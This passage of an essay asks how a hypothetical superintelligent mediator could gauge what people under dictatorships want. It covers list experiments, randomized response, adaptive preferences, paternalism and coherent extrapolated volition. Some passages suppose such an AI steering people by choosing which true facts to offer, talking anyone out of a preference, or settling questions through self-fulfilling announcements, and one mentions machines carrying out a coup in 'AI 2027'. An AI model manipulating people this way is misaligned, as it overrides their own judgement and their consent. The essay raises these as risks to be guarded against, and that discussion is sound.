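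The people in the square would be as surprised as the visitor, because they can't see each other's thresholds either. In Leipzig, about 70,000 people marched on 9 October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. When pollsters asked East Germans the following year whether they had expected a peaceful revolution, about three-quarters said it had taken them completely by surprise.

Kuran's theory explains revolutions better than it predicts them, since nobody can measure the thresholds in advance and people may not know their own. It also doesn't show that people in every quiet dictatorship secretly want to rebel, because a country can be calm when people are terrified or when they are fairly satisfied.

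Protests can mislead in the other direction. Carl (2026), in *Do Iranians Overwhelmingly Oppose the Regime?*, points out that Britain had many protests against its pandemic lockdowns even though the lockdowns were very popular. A mediator that wants to know what most people think needs a way to count how many people hold each view.

### Counting dissenters without identifying them

Survey researchers mostly use a method called the list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without learning who holds it. Suppose a pollster randomly splits 2,000 people into two equal groups. The control group gets four harmless statements, such as "I enjoy cooking", and each person says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average answer is 2.10. The other group gets the same statements plus "I support the leader", and the average is 2.62.

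Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.52 must come from the fifth statement. It adds one to each supporter's count and nothing to anyone else's, so 52% of people support the leader. If 80% say they support him when asked directly, roughly 28% of the population is pretending.

This secrecy makes the estimate much less precise, because people's counts also vary with how they feel about cooking. With a standard deviation of 1 in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1000 + 1/1000), or about 0.045. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 9 points either way, so the leader's support could be from 43% to 61%, and the pollster couldn't say whether he has a majority. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 8,500 people in each group.

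The method can also fail to hide a person's answer. A woman who agrees with none of the five statements has to answer zero, which tells the pollster that she doesn't support the leader. Researchers reduce this risk by choosing the harmless statements so that few people reject all of them. They also try to avoid statements that an informer could check, such as whether someone goes to a sports match every week. Interviewers working face to face have noticed people counting on their fingers, which can reveal which statements they agree with.

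### Putin and Castro

In early 2015, Timothy Frye and three other political scientists ran the best-known list experiments on support for a dictator. In *Is Putin's popularity real?* (2016), they estimated that about 80% of Russians supported Vladimir Putin, within ten points of the share who said so when asked directly. In one round, they asked about 1,600 people how many politicians on a list they supported. The control group saw three names and averaged 1.11, while the group that saw the same names plus Putin's averaged 1.92. The difference implies 81% support, compared with 86% when people were asked directly, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The results suggested that Putin really was popular.

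The same team repeated the experiments in 2020 and 2021, around the time the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned and arrested. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports that the list estimates were this time 9 to 23 points below the direct answers. Taken at face value, most of them put Putin's support below half. But the team had also run the experiment on people Russians have no need to pretend to like, including Fidel Castro and the long-dead Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

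| Person | Survey | Support, asked directly | Support, by list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladimir Putin | March 2021 | 63% | 40% and 44% (two lists) |
| Fidel Castro | March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Alexei Navalny | March 2021 | 22% | 23% |
| Vladimir Putin | June 2021 | 69% | 46% and 48% (two lists) |
| Leonid Brezhnev | June 2021 | 61% | 39% |

Support for Castro and Brezhnev fell by 22 points each in the list version, about as much as support for Putin. This suggests that something other than fear was lowering the numbers, unless Russians were also afraid to admit disliking Castro. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer, an error that researchers call artificial deflation. The error was no smaller in June 2022, when the team replaced the politicians on the control lists with statements about things like reading newspapers. Putin's support then fell by 29 points and Castro's by 31.

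Frye and colleagues conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated, though they can't rule out some lying. If they are right about the undercounting, Navalny presumably had more support than he seemed to, because his list estimates should have fallen below the direct ones but stayed close to them. They also consider the possibility that the error differs from one politician to the next, in which case these lists can't measure anyone's popularity.

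This makes other results from Russia hard to interpret. Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Solid support or secret dissent?*, surveyed 3,000 Russians online during the first months of the invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 71% supported the war, but the list estimate was 61%. The whole gap could be miscounting rather than hidden opposition, since in June of that year the list estimate of support for Castro was 14 points below the direct one for no political reason. Frye and colleagues also mention an online Russian experiment in which the error inflated Putin's support instead.

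More recent Russian surveys have used other methods. Meduza's *81% of Russians support ending the war as early as tomorrow* (2026) covers a poll from May 2026, in which only 9% wanted to fight on until complete victory. That poll calls for caution because an institute based in Kyiv ran it and because it used direct questions. Riddle's *Russians want peace, but on their own terms* describes a more useful design, a conjoint experiment with 3,600 Russians in July 2025. Each person chose between continuing the war and starting talks on certain conditions, which varied at random. Researchers can compare many such choices to estimate how much each condition matters, without asking anyone to defend it. A negotiator needs this kind of information, since almost everyone is for peace on some terms.

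### How much do people in China conceal?

Direct surveys in China regularly find around 90% support for the government. In *Making the List*, Nicholson and Huang (2022) surveyed 1,602 internet users in spring 2018, just after China abolished presidential term limits. When asked directly, 90.4% said they trusted the central government. The list estimate was 76.7%, still a large majority.

Opinion about the term limit was different. Of the people who took a side when asked directly, 59.6% supported abolishing it, but the list estimate was 22.6 points lower. Nicholson and Huang found no evidence that a majority supported the change, though their margin of error was too wide to show that a majority opposed it. Many people seem to have trusted the government but disliked one of its most important decisions, which a mediator would have missed by asking only about trust.

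Other studies disagree about how much people hide. Nicholson and Huang cite a face-to-face survey from 2012–13 with a gap of only 4 points, and two online surveys with gaps of 25 and 28. One of the online surveys was by Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg. Their earlier working paper, *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, gave gaps of 16 to 22 points on four questions. Robinson and Tannenberg found the most self-censorship among people who were wealthy, urban, female or young.

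Two larger online surveys, with about 2,000 people each, took place in June and November 2020. In June, 94% of respondents said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership when asked directly, while the list estimates were between 65% and 70%. When asked directly, 86% said China's system of government was the best one for the country, compared with just over half in the list version. Among people who said they wouldn't protest, only 8% directly gave fear as the reason, but in the list version nearly 40% of all respondents agreed that fear kept them from protesting.

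The researchers call these figures an upper bound on support for the Communist Party, because people may have worried that someone was monitoring their answers online. They would be an upper bound if fear were the only source of error. But if Chinese respondents also undercount long lists, as Russians seem to, real support could be higher than the estimates. Nobody knows whether the error from fear or the error from undercounting is larger.

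The 2020 surveys also suggest that ethnic minorities have the most to hide. When asked directly, they were more likely than the Han majority to say that they supported Xi. In the list version, their support was about 20 points lower than the Han majority's. Anyone relying on direct questions would have concluded that the most heavily repressed people in China were more loyal than the majority.

### Two surveys of Iran

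In June 2024, 77,216 people in Iran filled in a questionnaire from GAMAAN, a research group based in the Netherlands. GAMAAN weighted the answers to match the literate adult population, and its *Iranians' Political Preferences in 2024* (2025) reported that around 70% opposed the continuation of the Islamic Republic. Also in 2024, the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) asked Iranians whether another form of government should replace the Islamic Republic. According to Carl, 80% said no.

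These results would lead a mediator to bring very different demands to the ruler. It should discuss his departure if it relies on GAMAAN's figures, but perhaps prices if it relies on CISSM's. Inflation was the most common answer, at 23%, when Iranians named their country's biggest problem in CISSM's *March 2024 National Probability Sample Survey* (2025). Carl adds that only 9% chose "more democratic and free" as the one thing they would change about Iran.

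The surveys probably disagree mostly because different people answered them. GAMAAN distributes its surveys through social media and Psiphon, a tool for getting around internet censorship, so people choose whether to take part, and those who hate the government are likely to be keener. As evidence, Carl cites a 2020 GAMAAN survey in which a third of Iranians described themselves as atheists, humanists or people with no religion. In the World Values Survey that year, only 4% said religion was not at all important to them. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the questions differ and Iranians who have lost their faith have good reasons not to tell an interviewer.

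GAMAAN's researchers reply, in an article republished as CPNN's *Iran protests 2026* (2026), that by 2025 about 90% of Iranian internet users relied on tools of this kind, so the users are no longer a small group of dissidents. This addresses who could have answered the survey, but those who chose to answer may still differ from those who didn't.

CISSM's sample of about 1,000 people avoids that problem because the researchers select people at random rather than relying on volunteers. But people chosen by a stranger have to wonder who is really asking. CISSM ran a list experiment to check whether people were lying, and Carl takes the small gap as a sign that few were. However, the statement in that experiment was about whether the system of government *will* change, and someone who wants it to change could honestly answer that it won't. Carl admits that dissidents may also have refused to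 take part.

Since then Iran has been through mass protests, a war and the assassination of its supreme leader, so both surveys are out of date. In a 2026 survey described by The Jerusalem Post, only 13% wanted to live under the Islamic Republic, and 25% wanted a non-federal monarchy. GAMAAN (2026) asked about protest slogans, and 54% agreed with "Long live the Shah" while 31% disagreed. Even in a sample that probably leans towards the opposition, people agree much more about rejecting the Islamic Republic than about what should replace it.

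The Iranian government also seems to want to know what its people want. George Magazine's *Leaked Iran report finds record public anger* (2026) repeats a claim by the news site IranWire that an official's confidential report, drawing on a May 2026 poll, put support for either deep reform or replacement of the system at nearly three-quarters. This is a third-hand account of a leak, so it is weak evidence. Even if the figure is real, it is of limited use to a mediator because it combines people who would keep the Islamic Republic with people who would abolish it.

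Surveys and interviews work worst in the countries where a mediator would have the strongest reason to use them. In North Korea, even a bad survey is barely possible. GZERO Media's *Hard Numbers* mentions a small study inside the country in which 68% didn't regard the United States as an enemy. Most other evidence comes from people who got out. *The Hollowing Out of Kim Jong Un's North Korea* (Lee, 2024) describes South Korean interviews with 6,300 defectors, 71% of whom said that surveillance had increased under Kim. Defectors, like other exiles, are more reliable on what the government does than on what those who stayed would want.

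### What a superintelligence could add

The simplest improvement would be to survey more people. With a million people in each group, the margin of error on the invented list experiment would shrink from 9 points to about 0.3. The error that ruined the Putin estimates wouldn't shrink, because people would still undercount the items on long lists. A superintelligence could at least run many more checks like the one on Castro. It could also hold long private conversations with people in their own dialects and ask what they meant by "change", which can't be learned from a list experiment.

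But people would have to believe that the conversation was private. Someone in Tehran who gets a friendly message from an AI can't tell whether it comes from a benevolent superintelligence or from the Ministry of Intelligence. Rulers have set this trap before. In 1956 and 1957 Mao invited the Chinese to criticise the Party, and then punished hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom had taken him at his word. So even a sincere mediator might get the same careful answers that people would give the secret police.

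Instead of asking people, a superintelligence could infer their opinions from behaviour, such as what they search for or how promptly they put out flags. Researchers already attempt this on a small scale. *Measuring Political Support Under Censorship*, a 2026 preprint, combines GAMAAN's survey with digital traces and data on that January's protests to estimate support for Reza Pahlavi, the last shah's son, among Iranians who oppose the regime and name a preferred leader. Any such correction for censorship requires an assumption about how much people are hiding, which is what researchers are trying to find out. Behaviour can also mislead, since someone who hangs out a flag within minutes may be patriotic or very frightened.

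The more serious objection is that people who hide their opinions have usually chosen to. A superintelligence that infers those opinions anyway is doing what political police do, even if its motive is kinder, and it gives people no chance to decline.

Anonymity that doesn't depend on anybody's promise would be better, and a basic version needs only a coin. This version is a variant of a method the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965. Before answering "Do you want the ruler to go?", each person secretly tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she tosses again and says yes for heads and no for tails. People who want the ruler gone will say yes three times in four, and everyone else one time in four. If 45% of the answers are yes, about 40% of people want the ruler gone, but no single yes proves that the person who gave it does.

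A secret police force can arrest people without the proof a court would need. If 40% of the population want the ruler gone, a yes raises the chance that the person who gave it is one of them from 40% to 67%, which is plenty for an arrest. More randomness gives more protection. If people told the truth only one time in ten and otherwise answered at random, a yes would raise the chance only to about 45%. A pollster would then learn almost nothing from a sample of ordinary size, but a sample of a million people would give an estimate accurate to within about one point. This is probably where a superintelligence could improve most on human pollsters, because it could question enough people to get an accurate estimate despite the randomness.

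The protection weakens with each question. Suppose the mediator uses the original coin method for five questions that a dissident would truthfully answer yes to and a loyalist no. About a quarter of the dissidents will say yes all five times, and anyone who does has a more than 99% chance of being a dissident. The mediator would learn much more from an hour of talk about someone's village, job and hopes than from a coin-toss answer, but those details would also identify her. It can't get both rich answers and strong anonymity from the same person, so it would have to choose, or explain the danger and let her choose.

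### What the answers could do

A government could use any record of who opposes it to decide whom to arrest. Even if the mediator never misused such a record, the mediator's controllers could demand a copy, a thief could steal one, or the ruler could ask for it as a condition of a deal. In March 1943 the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's population registry because the German occupiers were using its careful records to find Jews. The clerks who compiled most of those records had meant no harm. The mediator should therefore avoid creating such a record by adding up the answers as they arrive and keeping only the totals. A cryptographer might be able to verify that it did this, but most of the people answering would have to take somebody's word for it.

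Totals can be dangerous too. If a survey shows that 90% of one district or one ethnic minority want the ruler gone, he can punish the whole group without knowing how any individual answered. The Chinese results by ethnicity suggest that the groups who conceal the most may be the ones an accurate count would endanger most. A mediator may have to avoid collecting results by district or ethnicity, even though it then can't tell whether a settlement that suits the majority would be a disaster for the minority.

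Asking can also change what people think. Fisman, Li and Miao (2025), in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, showed people in China short videos about a proposed security law. Nationalist videos reduced viewers' willingness to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, and critical videos increased it by 6.6. If a short video can do that, a private conversation with a highly persuasive superintelligence could do much more, even if the superintelligence only meant to ask. It would need to check its effect on people's answers, for instance by having some people answer a short written question before any conversation and comparing their answers with everyone else's.

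Then somebody has to decide whether to publish the results. In experiments in Russia, people who learned that Putin was less popular than they had thought supported him less, and the change seemed sincere. Publishing an accurate poll is therefore a political act. In the square where the woman shouted alone, two of the bystanders would each have joined in if they had two companions. If they had known about each other, they could have stepped forward together, and everybody else would have followed. A mediator that told them would have started a revolution by giving them correct information. If its estimate was wrong by 20 points, as the lists in Russia may have been, it would have sent them to face the police with too few supporters.

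Keeping the results secret isn't neutral either, because only the mediator would then know how strong each side in the negotiation was. Telling only the ruler would be worse, since he could use the warning to prepare a crackdown. It is probably fairest to tell people before they answer what the mediator will publish, when, and in how much detail, so that anyone who finds the plan too dangerous can decline to take part. Some of those who do answer will sincerely say that they are content with their government.

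## When people say they are content

Sincere contentment is harder for a mediator to handle than fear, because there is no hidden opinion to uncover. In 2009 a group of Saudi women started a campaign called "My Guardian Knows What's Best for Me". Saudi women then needed a male guardian's permission to marry or travel abroad, and the campaigners wanted to keep this rule, which activists were trying to end. Their petition also demanded punishment for people who called for equality between men and women, and it gathered more than 5,000 signatures in about two months. Some signatories may have wanted to please their husbands, but it would be odd to assume that none of them meant it. Many Bhutanese were similarly reluctant when their king introduced elections.

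If a mediator always believes people who say they are content, a government can keep control of them forever by training them well enough. But the mediator would have no reason to consult them if it always discounted their answer.

### Sour grapes

An adaptive preference is a sincere preference that a person forms by getting used to having few options. The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster introduced the term in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox really stops wanting the grapes, whereas Havel's greengrocer is only pretending. Elster held that this change happens unconsciously, to relieve the discomfort of wanting something out of reach, and that the resulting preference is irrational. He didn't object to people adjusting their wishes on purpose, as a woman might if she moved to a village without a cinema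 and decided to take up birdwatching instead.

Amartya Sen used the same idea to argue against measuring people's welfare by how satisfied they are. He wrote that a hungry and sick person can be fairly happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies". His best-known evidence is a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5% of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of widows, although the widows were generally worse fed and worse cared for.

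Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, has drawn up a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, including taking part in political choices. Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that Nussbaum thinks people who don't want something on the list have adaptive preferences, meaning preferences deformed by injustice, ignorance or unthinking habit. A mediator that used her list would conclude, before asking anybody, that a contented subject of a dictatorship was mistaken. The list may be right, but the people concerned didn't draw it up.

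The philosopher Serene Khader thinks that outsiders are too quick to call a choice adaptive. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of her 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they make three characteristic mistakes:

- They treat a choice as a full account of what someone wants, when it only shows how she ranks the options she has. A man who never asks for elections may simply prefer a quiet life to prison.
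- They overlook a trade-off that somebody else has imposed. Khader's example is a woman who risks catching HIV because refusing her husband could cost her her income and her physical safety. A father who joins the ruling party so that his daughter can go to university is in a milder version of the same position.
- They mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. A mediator might do this in a village that settles its disputes through elders and has never wanted a ballot box.

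Khader also rejects Elster's view that adaptive preferences are irrational. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, that formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person might give up after examining it and experiencing something better. She thinks an outsider who suspects such a preference should start with only a vague idea of what it means to live well and work out the rest with the people concerned. The reviewer is sympathetic but wonders why a sensible choice in a bad situation should count as an adaptive preference. Khader admits that the difficult cases are people who really don't prefer to flourish.

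Her method would be less safe if a superintelligence used it. Someone who gives up a preference after talking to an aid worker probably didn't hold it very deeply. But a superintelligence might be able to talk anybody out of anything, and then every preference it disliked would count as adaptive. In another passage, which Robeyns quotes, Khader asks instead whether the person would have formed the preference in better conditions. The answer doesn't depend on how persuasive anyone is, but it requires a guess about a life the person never led.

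Nobody knows how common adaptive preferences are. Tania Burchardt studied people born in Britain in 1970 and found that their aspirations depended on their social background. Even among 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. David Clark, writing about poor countries, concluded that the evidence "only provides limited support for the adaptation argument". Neither studied dictatorships. A mediator would need to know what a group would want without the background that shaped its wishes, and a comparison like Burchardt's can show only that background has shaped them.

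### What makes help paternalistic

Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines an act as paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person hasn't consented, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will do the person good. The interference doesn't have to involve force. It can include lying or withholding information that someone has a right to have. Dworkin finds other cases harder to classify, such as a wife who hides her sleeping pills because her husband may be suicidal. She does it for his good and without asking him, but it isn't obvious that she has limited his liberty.

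Dworkin also distinguishes acting without people's consent from acting against their will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person may have neither consented nor refused. A mediator that met only Parry's weaker standard, the absence of a valid refusal, would therefore still be acting without consent.

Jonathan Quong, in *Liberalism Without Perfection* (2011), defines paternalism by its motive instead. On his account, you treat someone paternalistically if you try to do him good because you think poorly of his ability to manage his own affairs, even assuming he has the relevant information. You can do this without interfering with him. Suppose a friend helps with your rent but pays your landlord directly because she expects you to waste the money. You have lost nothing, but you have some reason to feel insulted. Quong thinks that treating an adult as unable to pursue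 his own good diminishes his moral status.

Critics question why it is wrong to act on a poor opinion of somebody if the opinion is well founded. Volberg (2015), in *Implications of Paternalism and Buck-passing*, argues that Quong's account makes impossible demands on us, given that paternalism is normally wrong and we have a duty to reduce wrongness in the world.

These objections have more force when the helper is a superintelligence. By definition, it is far better than the people it helps at nearly everything, so it will always have good grounds to doubt their political judgement. If doubting them were enough to make its help paternalistic, all its help would be paternalistic. Quong's account is more plausible, and closer to what he wrote, if doubt makes an act paternalistic only when it is the reason for acting.

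Suppose the mediator leaves an awkward clause out of the summary it gives to villagers because it thinks the clause would upset them needlessly. Dworkin would call this interference, since people have a right to know what is in their own settlement. If the mediator instead broadcasts uncensored news that anyone can ignore, it interferes with nobody. Quong could still object that the broadcast insults people if the mediator's reason was that they are too foolish to choose their own news. It would not be an insult if the reason was that the government had been jamming foreign stations.

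### When the contented live next door to the discontented

Dworkin and Quong both describe one person acting on another, but in a country of ten million, six million might want political freedom while four million are content without it. Giving the six million what they have asked for isn't paternalism towards them. The four million get a change they didn't want, but the mediator is making it for the sake of the six million, not for the good of the four million.

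People who say they are content may still have a complaint, but they are more like voters who lost than patients whose doctor overruled them. The mediator can answer them by showing that it weighed their interests fairly, without having to prove that they are wrong about their own lives.

The complaint is more serious for some freedoms than for others. In 2019 Saudi Arabia let women over 21 travel without a guardian's permission. A woman who trusts her brother's judgement can still ask him before she books a flight. Nobody has to use the freedoms to speak or to leave the country either. The woman has lost a country in which other women need permission too. The petitioners of 2009 evidently cared about that, since they wanted to punish the people who disagreed with them. Most liberals would give little weight to a wish about how others must live, but somebody who sees a community's shared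 piety as a good in itself would give it more.

Nobody can opt out of a change of ruler. If six million people want elections and four million want to keep the king, they can't both get what they want. If only one person in ten wants the king gone, those people still have just as strong a claim to say so safely, but only a weak claim to have him removed.

A mediator could also abuse this reasoning. If it privately believed that the four million would be better off free, it could always find someone else who wanted the change and claim to be acting for them. One check is whether it would ask for the same terms even if those terms did not benefit the four million.

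### Coherent extrapolated volition

A superintelligence might try to look beyond people's present wishes and work out their extrapolated preferences, meaning what they would want if they were better informed and had more time to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this as the goal for a superintelligence in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He was writing about all humanity, so a mediator that extrapolated the wishes of one country would be adapting his idea.

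Yudkowsky's simplest example is Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him A wouldn't help him, so in one sense he wants B. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition.

To find people's volition on harder questions, the machine would model their minds, then improve the models to work out what we'd want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". The last part means applying each person's own standards. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it, then killing Steve isn't part of his volition. The models would also develop together, because people form their values partly through each other. The machine would act only where the extrapolated wishes of many people agreed. A firm preference held by 10% could outweigh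 a confused one held by 60%, so this isn't quite majority rule.

Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolation less trustworthy:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If the model of a villager might or might not end up wanting elections, depending on chance, the villager has no definite volition about them.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. Some people would complain about censorship if it stayed and about insolent newspapers if it went.
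- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. At a short distance, she would readily agree once somebody explained it. At a medium distance, she would need a long education first. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible.

All three should make the machine more cautious about causing something than about preventing it, so it would be slow to act on people's approval and would check carefully for objections. If people's wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, it should stop instead of guessing. By the end of the paper, Yudkowsky had come to think humanity might choose the rules about agreement and influence later, and he wasn't sure they belonged in the starting design.

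The purpose was to keep the programmers' values out. Yudkowsky thought programmers deserve no bigger vote than anyone else, and that anyone who wrote ten moral principles into a machine would get several wrong. He imagined advising al-Qaeda programmers who didn't want to ruin the future. They would never adopt his values, but they might agree to distrust their present selves and include everyone in the extrapolation. He concluded that he should follow the same advice.

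This has some appeal for a mediator facing contented people. If the mediator overruled them, it would at least do so in the name of their own better judgement rather than its makers'.

### Which better self?

How to improve a person is already a question of values, though. Take a devout man who supports his government because it enforces religious law. If the mediator begins by giving its model of him more facts, including facts about other religions, the model may lose some of his faith and stop objecting to a free press. If it begins by making the model more like the better man he wishes to be, the model may become more devout and want most of the newspapers closed. Nothing about the man determines where to begin. The mediator also has to choose whose models grow up together, because models of Tibetans that grew up with each other might want something different from models that grew up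 with the whole of China.

Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He wrote that handing decisions to humanity "is still a decision", and that different starting designs might lead to different answers, each best by its own standard. He accepted this as long as life would be good under every answer. But for a real country, one answer might be a parliament and another a council of clerics, and people have fought civil wars over smaller differences.

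Different people's considered wishes may not converge either. In one online discussion, a participant argued that Kim Jong Un could live for a million years, with the smartest AI advisers and an enhanced mind, and would probably still never admit that murdering his brother was evil. (Kim's half-brother died after a nerve agent attack at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, and the US government holds North Korea responsible.) Another participant replied that the evidence for this was weak, because nobody has observed anything close to a million years of enhanced reflection. That is a good objection, but it applies equally to anyone who is sure that Kim would repent.

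The online essay *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* suggests that dictators do most of what they do to stay in power, such as buying off cronies and crushing rivals, and that few would keep it up if they no longer needed to. It doesn't claim that all minds converge. A commenter answered that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and that a zealot might still want sinners to burn after he had stopped believing in God. The essay also compares Putin's considered wishes with a universe empty of anything we value, and Russians could reasonably hope for better than that.

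Even a perfect extrapolation, like Renzo's predictions of what a people would choose, would not amount to consent. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would be obliged to change their opinions to match the extrapolation, and that between friends, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter. He based that rule on how badly people predict each other and how much they like to meddle, and he thought that machines would call for different precautions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, recommends the goal only to people who are extremely confident that they can align a machine on complicated targets.

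Yudkowsky's idea of distance suggests a more modest use for extrapolation. If the distance is short, people would agree as soon as somebody explained, so the mediator can explain and find out whether they do. But people couldn't tell a long-distance result from the mediator's own opinion. Prediction is most useful for warning people before they sign if the mediator expects them to bitterly regret a clause. Yudkowsky also considered appointing a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and return a single yes or no, and the population is the natural judge of a country's political settlement.

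### Wishes that change with the mediator and the government

Extrapolation also needs something fairly stable to start from. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticises AI research for treating the world as if it didn't react to the machine. In the usual mathematical model, a machine's action in a given situation leads to each possible next situation with a fixed probability. But people, institutions and other machines adapt when they see how a machine behaves. The probability then depends on the machine's whole policy, and data from before its arrival no longer describe the world it works in. A more capable machine gives everyone stronger reasons to adapt. Trivedi and colleagues conclude that we should ask which arrangements can last when everybody adapts to everybody else, instead of asking what humans want.

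Relying on an AI can change people's behaviour, as when radiologists lose their own skills, and it can change their preferences in the same way. Suppose that 35% of people want elections if they think it is a minority view, and 65% do if they think it is a majority view. Whichever figure the mediator announces will turn out to be right. The mediator could therefore decide the question without saying anything false, even though the people in this example aren't afraid or hiding anything.

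Governments shape preferences too, and Germany is the best-studied case because the border between East and West followed the Allied occupation zones, not the inhabitants' views. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), by Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, used surveys from 1997 and 2002. East Germans were more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide for people who were old, sick or out of work, even after allowing for differences in income. The gap was widest among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that the gap, which was already closing, would almost disappear in 20 to 40 years. About a third of the convergence came from older people dying and younger ones growing up, and the rest from people changing their minds.

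Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann objected in 2020 that the two halves of Germany had differed before the war, for instance in the size of the working class, and that about a fifth of East Germans left before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. Communism may therefore have caused less of the gap than it seems. But neither point easily explains why the gap shrank after 1997. A more important limitation for a mediator is that the surveys covered attitudes to the welfare state, and East Germans could want generous pensions without wanting the secret police back.

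Fuchs-Schündeln and Schündeln studied support for democracy itself in a 2015 article in *Science*, using about 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries. The longer people had lived in a democracy, the more they supported it. An extra eight and a half years of democracy had about the same effect as a secondary education instead of only a primary one.

So contentment under a dictatorship is weak evidence that people would reject freedom once they had lived with it. But the same findings undermine a popular defence of imposed reform, that people will be grateful later. They may well be grateful, partly because they have got used to the new order. By 2060 the Chinese voters in *AI 2027* might sincerely thank the machines for their coup, but they might also have grown fond of a quite different system if the machines had preferred to install that instead.

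### Lowering the branch

One could test Elster's fox by lowering the branch and seeing whether the fox eats the grapes. A mediator can test people's contentment in a similar way by giving them information, letting them try a reversible change, or giving individuals a way to leave. None of these requires the mediator to decide in advance that contented people are wrong.

Offering people information interferes with them least, but it may not be enough. Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Nearly half of them never used it, and those who did mostly ignored foreign news. Other students got the same access and a temporary incentive to read a foreign newspaper, and many kept reading after the incentive ended. They came to trust their government less and to expect slower economic growth.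 They may have wanted the news all along without knowing it, or the experimenters may have given them a taste for it, and the results fit both explanations.

A superintelligence could also steer people a long way by choosing which true facts to offer them. It would have less influence if people chose the questions. London and Heidari (2023) argue in *Beneficent Intelligence* that an AI system truly assists people only when it helps them pursue plans that matter to them, and that well-meant help which merely supplies something they lack can turn into unjustified paternalism. A farmer with no interest in press freedom may badly want to know what the factory upstream is putting in his water. If the police then stop him from telling his neighbours, he may become interested in press freedom, or he may still care only about getting cleaner water.

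Reversible trials have worked on less dangerous subjects. From January to July 2006, drivers had to pay to enter central Stockholm, a policy most residents had opposed beforehand. Traffic fell by about a fifth. The city then stopped charging, and seven weeks later just over half of its voters chose to bring the charge back. Most of the surrounding towns that held their own votes opposed it, but the national government reintroduced it.

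A ruler might agree to let a few provinces elect their governors for four years, after which the old system would return unless people voted to keep the new one. People who were content with the old system wouldn't have to organise to get it back. But a woman who called the governor a thief during the trial could be punished once it ended, so the agreement would need to protect her after that. Four years may also be too short. If attitudes take decades to change, as they seem to have done in Germany, the trial would show only people's first reaction to freedom, and a chaotic first year might put them off something they would have come to value.

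Letting individuals leave overrides the wishes of the fewest people, because those who go don't decide anything for those who stay. It can also reveal much about what people want, as it did when so many East Germans left before the Wall was built. But people leave for better wages as well as for freedom, and someone who hates the government may stay because of an elderly mother. Leaving does nothing for people who want to live freely in their own country, and it's only possible if another country admits those who go.

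A right to return would let people try another country without giving up their own. By early 2022, South Korea's government knew of about 30 North Korean defectors who had gone back. Some had missed their families, and others had struggled in the South. Even these returns don't show that anyone prefers to live under Kim Jong Un, since a person who wants to see her children again has no other way to do it. If North Koreans could cross the border in both directions without endangering themselves or their relatives, a decision to stay would be much stronger evidence that they wanted to.

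## Turning many wishes into one negotiating position

Suppose the mediator has overcome all these difficulties and knows exactly what everyone in the country wants, including the people who are content. It still has to tell the ruler what the population as a whole is asking for, and knowing what each person wants doesn't settle that.

### Three majorities that contradict each other

Take a country with three options. E is elections now, P is a phased transition, and L is civil liberties under the present ruler. People rank them like this:

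| Share of population | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | E | P | L |
| 33% | P | L | E |
| 32% | L | E | P |

E beats P by 67 to 33, P beats L by 68 to 32, and L beats E by 65 to 35. Whichever one the mediator asks for, about two-thirds of the population would prefer one of the others. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

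If people vote on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the result. The mediator might follow what sounds like good procedure and first ask how the ruler should go, E or P, then whether people prefer the winner to L. E wins the first vote, L wins the second, and the ruler stays. If the first vote is between P and L, P wins and then loses to E. If it is between L and E, L wins and then loses to P. The option held back until the last vote always wins, so whoever sets the order chooses the outcome.

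Voters can respond by voting insincerely. When L is held back until the second round, the 35% who like it least can see that E would lose to it. If they vote for P in the first round, P wins with 68% and then beats L. But the order still determines the result, and a superintelligence would know the result of each order in advance, whether people vote sincerely or not.

### What Arrow's theorem says

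The obvious remedy is a better voting rule. In 1951 the American economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can have all the properties one would want. He considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent ranking for the group, and asked for three more things:

- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the group.
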